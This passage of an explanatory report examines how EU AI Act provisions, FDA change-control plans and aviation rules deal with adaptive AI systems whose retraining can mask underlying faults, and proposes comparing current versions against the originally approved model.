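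Whether such limits would reveal a compensated fault depends on what they measure. Suppose a provider declares that its image classifier's accuracy will stay between 90% and 95%. A hospital's scanner then deteriorates. Adaptation keeps accuracy at 93%, although the original version would now be only 80% accurate. The classifier is within its limits, so nobody has to investigate. If the provider had also declared that the adapted version would disagree with the original on at most 5% of images, that limit would expose the change, because two versions with accuracies of 93% and 80% on the same images must disagree on at least 13% of them.

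#### Faults between systems

A declared change can also cause a fault in another product. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients on the ward and gives earlier alerts for those with a high surgical risk. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly based on the ward system's output.

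The company behind the risk estimates recalibrates its model on newer data, as it had declared it would, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the anaesthetic and ward systems now receive estimates that follow a different pattern from those their makers tested them with. The ward system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. There may have been no substantial modification to any of the four systems, so Article 43 may not require a new assessment.

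#### Systems without a baseline

CERRE notes that general-purpose systems such as chat assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare them with. If a company turns one into a recruitment tool, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed. Until then, Article 43 does not apply to the assistant, however much it changes. General-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act.

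Even for high-risk systems, the line between a routine update and a substantial modification is unclear. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer retrains a recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different demographic groups. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026.

Medical devices must also comply with EU medical device law. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, finds it unclear how the two sets of rules apply together to a device that keeps learning. The Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

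### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for monitoring their systems in use. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes it as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems, which might catch the problem in the hospital CERRE describes.

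This provision has the best chance of the European ones of revealing a compensated fault, because "experience" can include much more than accuracy. Whether it reveals one depends on the plan. The provider in the scanner example would find nothing if it tracked only complaints and error rates, but would see the fall to 80% if it also ran the original version on recent images.

The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The 2026 regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies now have more freedom to fit a plan to their product, but they can also leave out comparisons that the template recommends.

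Providers must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm CMS, they must do so as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. This rule applies only after harm has occurred. If adaptation hid the fault, the causal link may be harder to establish.

### Change plans for American medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

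The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen and whether it will apply to every device or only to certain hospitals or patients. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and sets in advance the criteria each version must meet. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

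The plan cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends that it include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a new version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may face legal action, including seizure of the devices.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can release a version retrained to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real cases as the original. In another scenario, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan did not include it.

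#### Automatic and controlled updates

The guidance covers both updates that people review and "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but calls this an evolving area with added complexity. It suggests manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. The update in the intensive care example is controlled, because the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model and tests it before release. The guidance gives no figures for how many authorised devices learn continuously.

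#### What the required tests would show

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied. The law has a similar safeguard for new devices, many of which reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version that the FDA authorised before any planned changes. A later version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

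These comparisons could also reveal a compensated fault. Suppose a device detected 90% of cases when the FDA authorised it. Two years later, the original version detects only 80% of cases in current data, while a retrained version detects 90%. Something has changed in the patients, the equipment or the way staff record data. But the test checks whether the new version is good enough, so the manufacturer would record the 10-point difference as an improvement, even though it is also evidence of the fault.

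Even this requires the manufacturer to run the original version on current data. If it only looked up the original score of 90%, the two versions would appear equal. The guidance does recommend test data that represent current patients, and it lists data drift as a possible reason for retraining, so a careful manufacturer would probably notice the change. The FDA might not hear of it for some time, because the manufacturer keeps the records of planned changes and summarises them for the agency if it later applies for a new authorisation.

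### Learning in flight

The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the Article 15 duty on feedback loops, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Article 43's exception for declared changes is in a different part of the Act, so aviation rules do not have to include it.

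Aviation authorities have been cautious about AI systems that keep learning. In 2024, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covered only models that are frozen at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap of the same year distinguished "learned" systems, which finish training before approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. Neither document included a way to approve learning in flight. Aviation approval depends on showing beforehand how a system will behave, and a system that changes afterwards would need continuing checks.

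Freezing a model keeps it from hiding a fault by changing its parameters, but its control actions can still hide one. This happened on the China Airlines 747 and Comair flight 3272, whose autopilots did not learn but compensated for the faults. The bank warning that the NTSB recommended after the Comair accident addresses such compensation more directly than a ban on learning, because it would alert the crew while the autopilot was still trying to correct the problem.

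### How strict the limits should be

The main argument for strict limits is that approval means little if the product can change freely afterwards. An automatic update may reach every user before anyone has examined it, and its errors may be hard to see in the metrics the company tracks.

The main argument against rules that restrict updates is that a frozen model also degrades, as Kopanitsa's clinical systems did. The non-adaptive forest that Minato and colleagues tested was much less accurate than the adaptive one after a severe shift. A rule that delays every update also delays the ones that repair faults.

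A hypothetical example compares the risk of delaying updates with the risk of releasing them unreviewed. Suppose a hospital network uses a frozen model for 10,000 patients a month, and its error rate rises by half a percentage point each month. If approving an update takes six months, the delay causes 50 extra errors in the first month, 100 in the second and 1,050 over the full six months. An unreviewed update that raises the error rate by 5 percentage points causes 500 extra errors a month, matching that total in just over two months. Strict review is worth the delay if bad updates are common or hard to notice, but not if they are rare and staff can reverse them within days.

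CERRE warns that companies could face a heavy burden if regulators treated every outside test of a new version as a release. Members including Apple and Microsoft provide support or input for its research series, though the paper's author takes sole responsibility for the content. CERRE also notes that under general EU product guidance, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. This makes strict rules less burdensome than they first appear.

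Stricter limits would still be a crude way to reveal faults that a model has learned to compensate for, because a frozen model exposes a failing scanner only by giving patients worse results. Regulators could instead let the model adapt but require the company to run the original version regularly on a sample of current cases and report any marked fall in the original's accuracy. Manufacturers that follow the FDA's guidance already do much of this comparison, and the Commission could include it in its 2027 monitoring template. Companies would have to pay for the extra computing and for correct labels. They would also have to investigate harmless changes, which would become more common as the original version aged.
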